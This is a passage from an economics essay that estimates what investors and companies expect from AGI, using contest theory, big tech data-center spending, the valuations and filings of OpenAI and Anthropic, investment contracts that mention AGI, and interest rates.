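If players spend 1.7 times the predicted amount, reversing the formula overstates the prize by a factor of 1.7. In the earlier example, where five firms spend $2.45 trillion, correcting for this reduces the implied prize spread from $3.1 trillion to about $1.8 trillion. The only five-player result in Sheremeta's review has the largest excess, 3.56 times the predicted amount, which would reduce the spread to about $0.9 trillion. But those players competed only once and had no chance to learn. The smallest significant excess, 10 percent, gives $2.8 trillion. This range is about threefold, much narrower than the fiftyfold range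 that came from varying the probability that the prize exists and the share of spending that is for the race.

It is doubtful that the correction applies to companies at all. Boards decide in groups, and in one experiment pairs who decided together spent 25 percent less than individuals, which would still have left them about 46 percent above the prediction. Players also spent less when they had earned their budget than when the experimenter gave it to them. By analogy, a company investing its own profits might be more careful than a startup investing other people's money, although a startup also has to persuade investors to provide it.

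Budget limits could make the correction increase the error. In the experiment where players could spend at most 20 on a prize of 72, reversing the formula gives a prize of 50, which is too low. A lab that expects a prize of trillions of dollars but can raise only tens of billions may be in the same position, in which case dividing its spending by 1.7 would make the estimate worse.

The enjoyment of winning leads students to overspend on an $8 prize, but if that enjoyment is worth the same amount whatever the prize, nobody would spend an extra trillion dollars for it. However, the prestige of building AGI first and the rivalry between executives might grow with the stakes.

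Experience also reduces overspending without eliminating it, but laboratory players gain that experience by seeing many contests end. Executives set budgets every year but have never seen a race to AGI end. They also face many of the same rivals each year, which could make it easier to jointly limit spending. When experimenters let two contestants talk to each other, the contestants usually colluded and spent almost nothing.

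Players overspend less when they split the prize in proportion to their spending than when one player wins it all. If AI developers expect to divide customers among themselves, a correction for overspending taken from winner-take-all raffles is probably too large.

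## What data center spending implies about expected returns

The $2.45 trillion in the contest examples comes from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Wachter and Wachter (2026). It is what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had spent or seemed likely to spend on capital expenditure from 2024 through 2027. Wachter and Wachter calculate how large a productivity gain would make that spending break even. Their calculation involves no race or prize, so the same total has a very different meaning than it does in the contest formula.

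### What the companies have spent and plan to spend

Capital expenditure by the five companies was flat in 2022 and 2023 and will be more than five times as high in 2026.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (latest) | 2027 (June estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
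| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | about 80 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 810 | 1,090 |

Wachter and Wachter took the figures through 2025 from the companies' annual reports. Most of their 2026 forecasts repeat what managers had told investors. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figures themselves because no company had given a number for that year. By their June figures, the five companies' spending in 2026 equals 2.4 percent of American GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom.

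Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the latest 2026 guidance from the four largest spenders at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft has cut its guidance by $5 billion since July because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027, up from about $55.7 billion the year before, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. If Oracle spends the new budget evenly, about $80 billion falls in the twelve months that Wachter and Wachter count as its 2026.

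The companies had spent less than half of the $2.45 trillion by the end of September 2026. They spent $607 billion in 2024 and 2025 combined, and Fitzgerald counts a little over $515 billion for the four largest in the first nine months of 2026. The rest is guidance or estimates, and the estimate for 2027 makes up nearly half of the total.

Newer forecasts suggest that the 2027 estimate is too low. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Colette Kress of Nvidia predicted about $1.3 trillion from the five largest, according to the stock-market article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. Nvidia sees chip orders early, but as the seller it also benefits when people expect high spending. The research firm TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion, but this covers nine companies, four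 of them Chinese, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

The companies' own statements also suggest that spending will rise. Alphabet expects clearly higher spending in 2027 and has $924 billion in purchase commitments, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026) reports that Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending. These commitments can run for many years, so they do not show how much the companies will spend in 2027.

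Accounting differences make the table less exact than it looks. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Wachter and Wachter use fiscal years through 2025 but roughly calendar years for 2026, so their figures omit Microsoft's spending from July through December 2025 and Oracle's from June through November 2025. According to the filings they cite, the missing spending totals about $70 billion.

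The companies' figures also differ in how they count leases. Meta's include repayments on finance leases, which work much like loans for buying equipment, while Amazon's and Alphabet's leave them out. Microsoft announced capital expenditure of $45.2 billion for July through September 2026, up 30 percent from a year earlier according to 聯合新聞網. That implies about $35 billion for the same quarter of 2025, but Wachter and Wachter take $19.4 billion from Microsoft's filing for that earlier quarter. The announced totals probably include leased equipment that the filing figure omits. If so, the table overstates Microsoft's growth from 2025 to 2026.

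Oracle's figures, by contrast, understate what it is building, because some customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own. The table also leaves out xAI and several smaller companies that rent out AI computing, which together may spend another $95 billion in 2026. And it includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

### From spending to a productivity gain

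Wachter and Wachter treat the five companies as a single AI sector that keeps building until one more dollar of capital would only break even, which is the paper's zero-profit assumption. They assume that investors require a return of 15 percent a year and that equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year, so a dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year to break even. If the companies expected to earn more than that on the last dollar, the implied productivity gain would be larger.

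Output in the model is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3),

where K is capital and z is productivity. Each extra dollar of capital adds less than the one before. When z doubles, the point at which one more dollar earns 40 cents comes at exactly twice as much capital. The amount of capital that companies want is therefore proportional to productivity, and a jump in one implies an equal jump in the other.

The calculation takes four steps.

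1. In 2022, the companies spent $155 billion. Assume that this only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out that year. Their capital was then 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion.
2. Shortly before 2024, productivity jumped by an unknown factor B, so the companies now want B × 620.
3. Over the next four years, they replace the old capital's wear for one year (0.25 × 620), build what is missing ((B − 1) × 620) and replace the larger stock's wear for three years (3 × 0.25 × B × 620). These add up to 620 × (1.75B − 0.75).
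4. Actual and projected spending is 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion. Setting the two totals equal gives

B = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69.

When B is 2.69, the three parts of step 3 are $155 billion, $1,047 billion and $1,250 billion, which add up to $2,452 billion. More than half of the money replaces worn-out equipment. If the companies had kept spending $155 billion a year, the formula would give exactly 1, meaning no gain.

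The formula omits the 15 percent required return because, assuming it stayed the same, it affects desired capital equally before and after the jump. If it had fallen to 8 percent, companies would have wanted a third more capital anyway, and the implied gain would drop to about 2.0. A lower required return could not explain the whole buildout in this model, since investors would have to accept a loss of about 4 percent a year.

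The result, 2.69, is the productivity gain in the AI sector that would make the spending break even. It doesn't measure a winner's prize, because Wachter and Wachter's model has no winner. Companies in the model would spend just as much if being first were worth nothing, since each data center has to earn back its own cost. The contest formula gave a prize spread of $3.1 trillion for the same $2,452 billion of spending, on the assumption that every dollar went toward beating rivals.

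The companies add $1,047 billion of capital, and each dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. Expected returns therefore come to about $420 billion a year, after operating costs but before depreciation.

### How much the estimate moves

Updating the spending figures changes the implied gain little. Using $810 billion for 2026 raises it from 2.69 to 2.74, and also using Kress's $1.3 trillion for 2027 raises it to about 2.9. Adding the missing $70 billion to the original total gives 2.75.

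The assumed depreciation rate matters more. Buildings and power equipment last longer than chips, and a combined rate of 15 percent a year lowers the gain to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter report this figure but keep 2.7 as their main estimate, arguing that the gain is a real change in productivity and should not depend on accounting conventions. That reason is weak, because they had to assume a depreciation rate to infer the gain from spending. If 15 percent is more realistic, 2.2 is the better estimate.

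In the model, the companies also close the whole gap in the first year, but actual spending rises steeply toward 2027, so less of the new equipment will have worn out by then. Starting with $620 billion, subtracting a quarter each year and adding that year's spending leaves about $2.16 trillion at the end of 2027, which is 3.5 times the original capital rather than 2.7 times.

The multiple is most sensitive to how much of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI. If half was unrelated, and that same $77.5 billion a year continued through 2027, the AI sector would have started with only $310 billion of capital, and the implied gain would be 4.4. The added capital would still be $1,047 billion, because the same unrelated spending is subtracted from the totals before and after the jump. The dollar figure is therefore more robust than the multiple. The added capital has to earn about $380 billion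 a year with 15 percent depreciation, and about $620 billion with the year-by-year calculation, so the original $420 billion is toward the low end of a fairly narrow range.

Higher prices for chips and memory complicate comparisons between years, because they can raise a company's budget without the company becoming more optimistic about demand. Meta said that an earlier increase in its 2026 spending forecast was partly due to more expensive components. Higher prices don't weaken the inference about required earnings, since a company still has to recover what it pays.

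### What the firm-by-firm results add

Wachter and Wachter also apply the formula to each company separately. The last column, derived from the same formula, shows how much capital each company adds.

| | Spending in 2022 ($ billion) | Spending in 2024–2027 ($ billion) | Implied productivity multiple | Capital added ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 | 254 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 | 181 |
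| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 | 260 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 | 250 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 | 102 |

The multiples mainly reflect where each company started, so they are a poor way to rank the companies by their faith in AI. Oracle's multiple is about three times Amazon's, but Oracle started with very little capital, while Amazon's 2022 spending included warehouses and delivery equipment. In dollars, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft add almost the same amount, and Oracle adds the least.

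Wachter and Wachter offer these results partly in reply to the objection that companies in a race may overinvest. Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed that when the winner takes the whole market, each competitor may invest as if it will get more than its share. The five companies are building for overlapping customers, so their combined spending could exceed what any consistent set of beliefs would justify. Wachter and Wachter find that even if each company expects to be the only survivor and builds solely for itself, it must expect its own productivity to at least double. They concede that if some companies fail, both the surviving capital and the resulting growth will be smaller.

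The reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that each company must expect a lot more business, but that business could come from rivals. If two equal companies each triple their capacity because each expects to take all the other's customers, the formula would give both a multiple of 3, although the whole market needn't grow nearly that much. One of them will be wrong, and neither company's spending shows whether it is betting on better technology or a larger market share.

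Wachter and Wachter also caution that their method infers the gain that managers believe has happened, and that managers could be as wrong as the companies that laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. They add that cautious managers may build too little, and companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices up. In either case, managers would expect a larger gain than the spending implies. Some executives publicly forecast far larger gains than the spending would require, as Wachter and Wachter note. They present their results as conditional on the companies, taken together, not destroying value.

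### Whether the spending reveals a belief in AGI

Wachter and Wachter come closest to addressing AGI in their scenarios for the years after 2027, where they assume a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Total productivity gain in the AI sector | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25 percent | 2.7-fold | 5 percent |
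| Transformative | 1 | 50 percent | 7.2-fold | 20 percent |
| Singularity | 2 | 25 percent | 19.5-fold | 58 percent |

The spending data do not support these probabilities. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, and they defend the choice by citing the wide spread of AI forecasts. They infer only the initial jump from spending through 2027, and that jump alone leads to the moderate scenario. Adding 5 percent to GDP would be a major economic event. The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated a far smaller productivity gain, about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. But 5 percent would still fall well short of what most people expect from machines that can do nearly all paid work.

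The spending is also compatible with companies that see no gain yet and are betting on AGI. In the model, companies respond to the chance of a jump as well as to one that has already happened. If they give probability p to a jump by a factor B in the coming year and otherwise expect no change, the capital they want rises by a factor of

[1 − p + p × B^(2/3)]^(3/2).

A guaranteed 2.7-fold gain, a 34 percent chance of a 7.2-fold gain and a 15 percent chance of a 19.5-fold gain all produce almost exactly the same factor. So an observer who saw only the data centers could not tell a company that was sure of ordinary growth from one that thought a singularity unlikely but possible. Wachter and Wachter rule out the second kind of company by assuming that nobody anticipated the later jumps before 2028. They acknowledge that dropping this assumption would lower their estimate of the initial gain.

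Spending after 2027 could help distinguish between these beliefs. Once the companies have the capital that a 2.7-fold gain justifies, in the model they spend only about $417 billion a year on replacement. The bank UBS forecasts $1.5 trillion of AI capital expenditure in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. UBS counts more companies, but that can't explain the whole difference. If the forecast is right, the companies must either expect a further gain or have expected a larger one from the start. Oracle, however, says its spending will peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then fall, which is closer to the pattern in the model.

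In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the investor David Cahn linked spending to AGI more directly. He asked readers to imagine a "market-implied AGI probability" that depends on total data center spending, and a second probability based on scientists' views. He thought the two were moving apart because companies were spending more while prominent researchers were pushing back their AGI dates, but he gave no number or formula.

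A simple version of the calculation shows what he would need. A project breaks even if the probability of AGI is

(cost − value without AGI) ÷ (value with AGI − value without AGI).

Suppose a group of data centers costs $100 billion and would be worth $60 billion without AGI. To expect to break even, the builder must think AGI is at least 29 percent likely if it would raise their value to $200 billion, but only about 4 percent likely if it would raise their value to $1 trillion. If ordinary customers alone would make the data centers worth $100 billion, the builder needn't believe in AGI at all. The implied probability therefore depends on a forecast of ordinary AI revenue, so spending alone can't show whether the builder is counting on AGI or on ordinary customers.

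Cahn claims that nothing short of AGI could justify the largest proposals, which then called for 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers. The moderate scenario supports about $1.76 trillion of capital, enough for 141 gigawatts at the $12.5 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter use, but only 44 at $40 billion, the highest estimate they cite. In this model, his claim about 100 gigawatts is therefore false at the lower cost but plausible at the higher one.

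He also sorted the companies by motive, with Microsoft and Amazon pursuing wider adoption of existing AI while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, bet on AGI. The companies' multiples don't match this division. Amazon's is the lowest and Oracle's the highest, as he would predict, but Microsoft's is well above Meta's. Oracle is also a doubtful example of a company betting on AGI, because it builds largely for customers under contract and reports $664 billion in contracted future revenue. Meta is a better example because it has no public cloud business and so can't rent out spare capacity that way, although it can use AI to sell more advertising.

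The other half of his comparison has held up poorly. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. They consider trends in both computing power and investment useful for prediction, but the two are not separate evidence. The models based on computing power use hardware investment as an input, so a rise in spending brings their AGI dates forward, and citing that spending as further support counts it twice. An informed bet on data centers also need not be a bet on AGI, since Microsoft, which has customers waiting for capacity, could know their demand well and have no view on AGI.

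Cautious finance departments could approve such sums without expecting AGI soon. The new capital has to earn between about $380 billion and $620 billion a year. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* reports that companies spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as two years earlier. At an annual rate, that is an increase of over $330 billion, about $240 billion of which came in the last twelve months. Only part of this revenue counts towards the required earnings, because electricity, staff and other operating costs come out of it, some of it goes to companies outside the five, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of the market. Even so, a finance department could reach the required earnings by assuming that cloud revenue will keep growing quickly for a few more years.

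Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the value they create does not apply to the required earnings of $420 billion a year. He measured profits above the normal return on capital, while the $420 billion consists of that normal return plus the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. A data center can earn it by charging customers what the computing costs to provide. Dividing $420 billion by 2.2 percent gives $19 trillion a year, well over half of American GDP, but that figure is not evidence that only AGI could justify the spending.

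Some of the cloud revenue depends on hopes for AGI, though not necessarily the hyperscalers' own. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on contracts in which OpenAI will use about two gigawatts of Amazon's chips and Anthropic up to five. Amazon can build for these customers without expecting AGI, as long as it expects them to pay. Whether they can pay depends on their sales and on how much investors will give them, so Amazon's spending partly reflects the beliefs of the labs' investors.

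## What lab valuations and investment contracts imply

The price of a lab's shares should depend more on what buyers expect from future AI than the value of a data center does. If AGI never arrives, the data center's owner can still rent it out, while a shareholder in OpenAI or Anthropic has less to fall back on. Part of a lab's valuation (its share price multiplied by the number of shares) reflects its existing business, and only the rest can be evidence of how large a prize investors expect from AGI.

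### What investors have paid

| | Valuation ($ billion) | Revenue, annual rate ($ billion) | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 157 | 3.7 | 42 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 500 | 13 | 38 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 852 | 23 | 37 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 1,250 | not public | – |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 183 | 3.1 | 58 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 380 | 8.2 | 46 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 965 | 19 | 51 |
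| Anthropic, November 2026 | 1,500 | 68 | 22 |

OpenAI's two 2026 valuations come from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and Anthropic's May valuation comes from Fortune (2026). The earlier valuations come from company announcements and press reports of the time. Each Anthropic revenue figure is four times the company's revenue in the last complete quarter before that date, calculated from its prospectus. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Its first two revenue figures are press estimates for the calendar year, and the third is four times the $5.7 billion that The Information reported for the first quarter of 2026, as cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

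OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between October 2024 and March 2026, but its ratio to revenue hardly changed. Anthropic's valuation rose by 55 percent between May and November 2026, while its revenue more than tripled. Revenue growth could therefore explain both increases without any change in what investors expect from AGI. However, investors may also treat revenue as a sign of which lab will win, so they could still expect a prize from AGI even if valuations follow revenue.

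xAI's valuations are harder to interpret. Investors valued the company at $24 billion in May 2024, and SpaceX took it over in February 2026 at about $250 billion, including the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so no outside buyer tested that price. Bloomberg had put xAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 at $107 million, apparently without X's advertising. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at $1.75 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), but that price also covers rockets and satellite internet.

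### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. In the first half of the year it had revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It also generated $3.9 billion in cash.

An accounting charge of $72.4 billion on financing that converts into shares, mainly convertible notes, makes up most of the net loss. Suppose a note converts into 1 percent of a company. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $965 billion, the note's value rises from $1 billion to $9.65 billion. The company records the extra $8.65 billion as a loss, although it has paid nobody. Amazon alone bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards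 the notes as already converted in practice. On that view, the charge mostly reflects the rise in investors' valuation of Anthropic.

Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 added third-quarter results. Revenue rose 47 percent, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, after growing 144 percent the quarter before. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating margin of 15 percent without stock-based pay and the donation charges, which is about $2.5 billion for the quarter, or $10 billion a year.

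### How the shares have traded

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began on November 19. The first trade was at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the price briefly implied a value above $2 trillion. The stock closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). It fell to $73.85 six days after the debut and reached $122.18 on December 3 (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). The next morning it touched $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 (TMTPost, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

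Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on December 3, at $122.18 a share, if employees' stock options and restricted shares are included. That estimate uses the share count of about 18 billion implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share, which includes them, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* notes. CNA gives a market value of only $1.63 trillion at $122.18, which implies about 13 billion shares, so it probably leaves them out.

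Sales of a small fraction of each company's shares set these prices. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished* reports that Anthropic's offering eventually raised $93.5 billion. At the offer price, that is about 6 percent of the company. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation comes from a sale of $11 billion in shares, less than 1 percent of the company. Investors who think the labs are overpriced can stay out of a private round, so the price mostly reflects the views of the most optimistic buyers.

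### Splitting a valuation into a business and a prize

Let V be the labs' combined valuation and B the part of it that the present business justifies. Let q be the probability that one of the labs wins the prize, t the number of years until then and d the annual rate at which investors discount future money. If the prize is worth W when it arrives, then

V = B + q × W ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ,

which rearranges to

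W = (V − B) × (1 + d)ᵗ ÷ q.

OpenAI is valued at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.63 trillion, or about $2.9 trillion together. Suppose that half of this reflects their present business, that the labs have a 30 percent chance of winning the prize in five years, and that investors discount at 15 percent a year. The other half, $1.45 trillion, would then have to grow to an expected $2.92 trillion over the five years. Dividing that by 0.3 gives a prize of about $9.7 trillion.

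| Assumption changed, all else as in the first row | Implied prize |
|---|---|
| None | $9.7 trillion |
| Present business is three quarters of the valuation | $4.9 trillion |
| Present business is one quarter of the valuation | $14.6 trillion |
| 60 percent chance of the prize | $4.9 trillion |
| 10 percent chance of the prize | $29 trillion |
| Prize arrives in three years | $7.4 trillion |
| Prize arrives in ten years | $20 trillion |
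| Discount rate of 10 percent | $7.8 trillion |
| Discount rate of 25 percent | $15 trillion |
| Anthropic's options and restricted shares included | $11.6 trillion |

Changing two assumptions at once widens the range. The prize is $2.4 trillion if present business makes up three quarters of the valuation and the chance of success is 60 percent, and $44 trillion if those figures are one quarter and 10 percent. The highest discount rate in the table, 25 percent, is probably too high. Startup investors often use such rates because most startups fail, but q already allows for failure, so this rate would count some of the same risk twice.

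Anthropic's present business is very hard to value. If its adjusted profit of $10 billion a year never grew, the business would be worth about $100 billion at a 10 percent discount rate, or 7 percent of the price at listing. That figure is too low, because a lab that stopped trying to grow could save a great deal of money by no longer training new models. But ordinary business growth could justify the whole price. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60 percent a year for four years from its third-quarter level, and it grew almost that much in the third quarter alone. Malik Ahmed Khan of the research firm Morningstar put fair value at $92 a share, above the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest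 in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

Subtracting PitchBook's whole forecast from the valuation, as if it were all present business, leaves little or nothing for the AGI prize. But the forecast may already include part of that prize, because a lab with $400 billion in revenue might be selling AI that does a large share of office work, which would be AGI under some definitions. In that case, the subtraction would make the prize look too small.

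The estimate also changes with market sentiment. Suppose Anthropic's present business is worth $750 billion, half of the company's value at the offer price. Using the larger share count, the rest of the company was worth about $580 billion at the low on November 25 and $1.46 trillion at the high on December 3. With q, t and d unchanged, the implied prize would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 in eight days. Probably no one learned enough about AGI in that time to justify such a change.

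### One prize or two businesses

Two labs are each worth over $1 trillion, which could mean that investors expect only one to win or that they expect both to last. Suppose that $1.45 trillion of each lab's value remains after subtracting its present business. If only one lab can win and each has a 15 percent chance, the winner must receive $9.7 trillion. If there is a 30 percent chance that both succeed together, each must receive $4.9 trillion. Share prices are the same in both cases, but the premium for finishing first is $9.7 trillion in the first case and zero in the second. Race models predict very different behavior in the two cases.

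Some investors have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, according to Nairametrics, on top of its Anthropic notes. Its investments suggest that it expects frontier labs to be valuable, but not that it expects either to dominate.

Changes in share prices might help show whether investors expect only one lab to win, which price levels can't. If they do, a lab's breakthrough should lower its rival's share price, but it can also raise that price by making AGI seem closer for every lab. Suppose two labs each have a 15 percent chance of winning the whole prize within five years, and a breakthrough at one raises its chance to 34 percent and the other's to 16 percent. The other lab's shares could then rise even though only one lab can win.

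The labs' valuations have mostly moved together. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, while potential buyers of Anthropic were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* gives OpenAI's original target as $1.5 trillion. Worries about data center spending were affecting the whole sector and would lower both valuations whether or not there will be a single winner.

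Anthropic's rise in 2026 is more informative because it was partly a gain on OpenAI. Anthropic's valuation overtook OpenAI's in May, yet OpenAI's had still risen by 47 percent by November. Investors were willing to pay more for a lab that had just lost its lead, which is evidence against a strict winner-take-all view. The evidence is only mild, because OpenAI may have regained ground by November. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models did badly against OpenAI's in the third quarter, and he notes that prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about 4 percent when its third-quarter revenue became known.

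Such a fall wouldn't prove that there is a single prize, because a lab that loses customers to a rival is worth less in any competitive industry. Anthropic's November 24 drop below its offer price doesn't prove it either. NDTV Profit cites competition from cheaper models as one concern, along with share sales by insiders and uncertainty about future data centers. Its shares had also missed a rally in AI stocks the day before. Cheap competitors would hurt Anthropic most if no lab could keep a lead, which is the opposite of winner-take-all.

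Anthropic's shares rose on November 30, the day it delayed its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, according to headlines collected in finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Swung From $115 to $74 in a Week* (2026). If investors thought a few weeks would decide who won an enormous prize, the delay should have lowered the price. But the shares were in the middle of a six-day rally, and index funds had to buy them around that date. Investors may also have expected the delay to prevent a costly accident.

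Researchers will be able to run a better test once OpenAI's shares also trade publicly, which the company plans for 2027. They could then measure how each lab's share price reacts within hours of the other's announcements, after subtracting the general movement of AI stocks. Until then, OpenAI's share price updates only every few months.

### Labs with little or nothing to sell

Investors valued some labs before those labs had anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever helped found in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, the Financial Times reported. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before it had released a product. It has since begun selling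 a tool for customizing models, so only that early valuation is close to a pure bet on future capability.

With B at zero, a valuation gives the product of the prize and the chance of winning it. Discounted at 15 percent a year over five years, $32 billion is the price of a 0.7 percent chance of $9.7 trillion, and $12 billion is the price of a 0.25 percent chance. Either valuation could also reflect a larger chance of a smaller prize. Investors didn't need to expect AGI if they thought a bigger company would buy the lab for its researchers. That hope was reasonable, since CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. These valuations show that investors will pay billions for a small chance at a very large payoff, but venture capital funds also do that in other industries.

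### Contracts that cap returns or mention AGI

When OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, it announced that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment and that anything beyond would go to its nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, however much AGI turned out to be worth. OpenAI evidently thought larger returns were possible, but the cap doesn't show how likely it considered them. It also doesn't show what the investors believed, because those who expected to make ten times their money lost nothing by accepting it.

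OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in May that the caps made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. If that was the real reason, OpenAI had moved away from the winner-take-all assumption. But it also needed money, and SoftBank had reserved the right to cut its investment sharply if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

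Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI under terms that excluded AGI from its license to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI. An investor that thought AGI was close and would account for most of OpenAI's value would hardly have agreed to this unless it expected to renegotiate. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI financially, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. That is about 1 percent of the $9.7 trillion in the illustration, but it was a threshold for ending Microsoft's rights, not a forecast of what AGI would earn.

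Microsoft and OpenAI announced a renegotiated agreement in October 2025. It requires an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and it lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models through 2032 even if they are AGI. Microsoft clearly wanted that access, but the deal also settled its ownership stake and OpenAI's cloud purchases, so outsiders can't tell what Microsoft gave up in return. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would still end once the panel confirmed AGI. A revision in April 2026 removed that condition, and the payments now run through 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology can do.

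Amazon and OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, paying $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. According to The Information, either a stock market listing or AGI would meet the conditions. Because a listing was the more likely of the two, the contract gives almost no information about when Amazon expects AGI or what it thinks AGI would be worth. It does show that Amazon was willing to treat AGI as an event that a contract can identify.

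Anthropic's shareholders face no cap on their returns, but they may not receive the whole prize if Anthropic wins. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people and the company's stated mission. Its seven founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a special share, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that 5 percent of the company's shares will go to a public benefit fund. An investor who expects the founders to give much of the prize away, or a government to tax or seize it, will pay less for the shares. The founders might still race for the whole amount, because they would decide how to use it.

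## What stock and bond markets imply

A lab's share price depends on what investors expect that lab to earn, while government bond yields should change if investors expect AI to transform the whole economy, regardless of how any one lab does.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. When many people think this way, savers become scarce, and the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, has to rise to attract them. Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect, because there is no point in saving for a future that nobody will live to see. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2026) make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. In a simple version,

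real rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of catastrophe − precaution.

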